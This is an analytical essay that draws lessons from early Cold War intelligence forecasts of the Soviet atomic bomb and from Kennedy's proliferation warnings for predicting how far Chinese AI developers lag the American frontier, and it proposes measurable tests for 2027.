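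An American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet atomic test on 3 September 1949, and the Air Force's technical memo on it is dated 19 September. The next day, CIA analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive. Burr blames the analysts' lack of contact with scientific intelligence. AI forecasters could make the same error by predicting a capability that some laboratory already has in private.

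**Domestic resources.** Soviet security kept analysts from observing the atomic bomb programme directly, so they relied on what they could measure, above all uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. In early 1947, however, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons could have yielded up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

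In their June 1947 report, the analysts mentioned that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but concluded that known ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They used the assumption to dismiss the evidence against it. This would have been harder if they had agreed beforehand that large calcium shipments would mean the uranium figures were wrong.

The forecasters had also looked for uranium ore mainly in the Soviet Union, but most of it came from other countries. A State Department memo that accompanied the joint estimate of July 1949 put Soviet uranium production at 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons, or about four-fifths, came from abroad, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Counting only Chinese-made chips in China's supply would be a similar mistake in a forecast for 2027.

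**Export controls.** Western governments restricted sales of equipment for processing uranium. A March 1948 CIA report relied heavily on the assumption that these controls were working, and concluded that equipment shortages were holding the Soviets back. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the expected date of the Soviet bomb slipped to 1953 or beyond. The controls may have delayed the bomb somewhat, but the analysts had little evidence of how much.

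**The leader's timetable.** The June 1947 report assumed that the Soviets had, at best, a small reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The United States tested a bomb 31 months after running that reactor. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date that the report called the "absolute lower limit". That date was about four months after the first Soviet test, so this crude calculation was much more accurate than the more elaborate estimates that followed.

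The forecast was still too late, partly because a follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's work. The Soviets knew that a bomb was possible, could read an official American history of the project, and had spies and German scientists. Burr writes that intelligence on the American programme saved them a year or two. Without it, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, within the range that the CIA gave in 1946. But as late as 1950, the CIA's analysts believed that Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project had brought no benefit.

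The State Department memo noted that there were "not even low grade rumors" of the Soviets producing or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor. The joint committee thought a Soviet bomb was impossible before mid-1951 without a graphite reactor, but it allowed for the possibility that they had one, so its earliest date was mid-1950. The memo also explains that military planners wanted to be on the safe side, so the estimate assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Three months later, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) concluded that the Soviets must have had a production reactor running since about October 1948, some nine months before the joint committee wrote its estimate.

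That later document compares the test with the earliest possible date, mid-1950, and doesn't mention the most probable one. Hillenkoetter did much the same before a congressional committee, calling the miss an "error of a few months". The test came ten months before the earliest date and 46 months before the most probable one. Officials who can choose the measure after the event will naturally choose the flattering one, so the scoring rule has to be set before the outcome is known.

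### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

The best-known forecast of nuclear diffusion erred in the opposite direction. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He later raised the possibility of 25 in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). By the end of 1975, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had an undeclared weapon.

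It is hard to call this a failed forecast, because Kennedy spoke of what might happen and gave no probability. A reporter had asked him about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban, and he offered the numbers as a reason to reach an agreement (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August, so the condition behind the warning had changed within five months, partly because people like Kennedy took the warning seriously.

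Still, treating the numbers as a forecast means assuming that countries able to build a bomb would choose to. An American experiment suggests that ability was not the main limit, at least for design. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment. It hired three physicists with recent doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics. The laboratory wanted to know whether they could design a bomb with "a militarily significant yield" from unclassified information alone, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Within three years they had produced a "credible" design, the National Security Archive reports.

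The experiment tests the assumption that secrecy holds followers back. Secrecy evidently didn't hold the physicists back from designing a weapon, but the nuclear-history blog Restricted Data points out that they never built anything. A real programme has to produce the fissile material, shape the parts, cast the explosives and assemble the device, which is far harder than designing it.

Compute is AI's equivalent of fissile material. Three talented graduates could probably learn how a large language model works from published papers, but they would need tens of thousands of chips to train one at the frontier. A forecaster who finds that the methods have leaked should therefore shorten d but not change R.

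Kennedy's warning is most relevant to the mid-sized states that might pool their compute. Even if they could assemble a third of their chips, their governments might not agree to do it. The assumption about motives is safer for Chinese developers, because Moonshot and Alibaba sell models and have customers and investors who want better ones.

### A bomb is a fixed target

The main weakness of the nuclear comparison is that the AI frontier keeps moving. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb from August 1949, and that bomb could destroy a city however much American designs improved. An AI developer 49 months behind the frontier in September 2026 would have nothing better than the models of August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The CIA's record is therefore a fair comparison for the Astra question, which concerns a fixed level of capability, but a poor one for forecasts about whichever American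 model is best at the time.

The hydrogen bomb is the closest nuclear equivalent of a moving frontier. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, "a scant nine months" after the first American test, according to the CIA's history staff, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. By that measure, the lag had fallen from 49 months to nine. But the 1953 device used a different, less powerful design, and the Soviets didn't test a two-stage bomb like the American one until November 1955, a lag of three years. As with Heim's forecast, the lag depends on what counts as a match.

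Copying an AI model also differs from copying the atomic bomb. Soviet spies could steal documents about the bomb, whereas a Chinese laboratory can send millions of questions to an American model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The American model's owner can stop this within days. Distillation therefore helps more than espionage did, but less dependably, so an estimate of how much time spying saved the Soviets can't be applied to AI.

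Detection is harder in AI than it was for the Soviet bomb. The Americans had fallout samples five days after the Soviet test, but training a model releases nothing comparable. A forecaster who waits for public evidence could therefore be wrong for longer than the CIA was.

The CIA expected nuclear weapons to spread later than they did, and Kennedy warned of a wider spread than occurred, so the nuclear record gives no reason to adjust every AI forecast in the same direction.

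### What mid-2027 can test

In autumn 2026 the US government restricted rented chips, and American laboratories strengthened their defences against distillation. These measures test two explanations of why Chinese developers stayed about six months behind. The developers may have depended on outside help (for example, an R of 16, an m of 4 and methods that improve threefold a year) or relied mostly on their own ability (for example, an R of 10, an m of 1.4 and methods that improve tenfold a year). Both explanations fit the 2026 lag, but they predict different results once the help shrinks.

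| What the restrictions achieve | Lag if outside help explains 2026 | Lag if own ability explains 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.1 months | 6.0 months |
| China loses a quarter of its compute | 7.4 months | 6.9 months |
| The same, and distillation ends | 13.6 months | 7.9 months |

If distillation helps half as much instead of ending, the outside-help explanation implies a lag of 10.5 months. A lag of ten months or more in mid-2027 would therefore favour that explanation. A lag of seven or eight months would be ambiguous, because it could reflect either capable developers facing effective restrictions or developers who depend on outside help facing weak ones. Telling these apart requires evidence of whether the restrictions worked, such as how many licences Washington granted and how much distillation American laboratories still detect.

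Tom's Hardware's forecast that the gap could grow to "up to nine months" is too loose to test the assumptions, because any gap shorter than nine months would also satisfy it.

**Separating chips from distillation.** The overall lag can't show which restriction mattered more. The formula contains only the ratio R/m, so halving Chinese compute and halving the help from distillation both move the lag from 6.1 to 9.2 months. Three other comparisons could help:

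- *Between companies.* Moonshot relied heavily on rented chips, so a shortage should hurt it more than DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's. By Anthropic's count DeepSeek also queried Claude heavily, so better defences against distillation should hurt it as well.
- *Between skills.* Hidden reasoning protects mathematics better than programming. If Chinese models fall behind mainly in mathematics, distillation is the likelier cause. A chip shortage should affect both.
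- *Between releases.* The loss of distillation should appear first in upgrades of existing models, and the loss of rented chips in late or missing flagships.

The average ECI lag from 1 April to 30 September 2027, measured under the one-point rule and in a single edition of the index, would be a better test than a single day's lag, which one release can move by almost three months. The same average for 19 May to 3 September 2026 was 5.7 months, which can serve as the baseline.

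Averaging makes a large difference. Suppose that outside help predicts a lag of 10.5 months, the other explanation predicts 7.9, and the reading is 10. If readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 months around the true lag, this reading is only 2.5 times as likely under outside help as under the other explanation. If averaging cuts the standard deviation to one month, it is 8 times as likely.

The table shows the levels at which the lag would eventually settle, but it may not have settled by mid-2027, because the rental rule's grace period runs until February and Chinese laboratories still have the answers they collected earlier. A long lag in mid-2027 would therefore be good evidence that the help mattered, but a short one would be only weak evidence that it didn't. The measurement would be worth repeating six months later.

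American progress can confound the result by widening the gap even when Chinese laboratories haven't slowed down. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 12 points in late October. Weeks later, Tom's Hardware put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, a gap of 18. The chip rule can't have caused this increase, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already finished and its score had gone up by a point. An American slowdown would narrow the gap and could hide damage to Chinese laboratories.

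DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips is another problem because it could delay the company's next model even if the restrictions had no direct effect. Beijing could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, Washington could suspend its rule, or a Chinese developer could keep its best model private. Any of these would change the public lag without showing which explanation was right.

In his article, Heim expected export controls to hurt China more as training clusters grow, since matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. If he is right, the lag should keep growing after 2027, whereas a one-time loss of chips would raise it and then leave it level. A second measurement in mid-2028 could distinguish these outcomes, because the lag would grow by about four months in the first year if Chinese compute only doubled each year while American compute grew fivefold.
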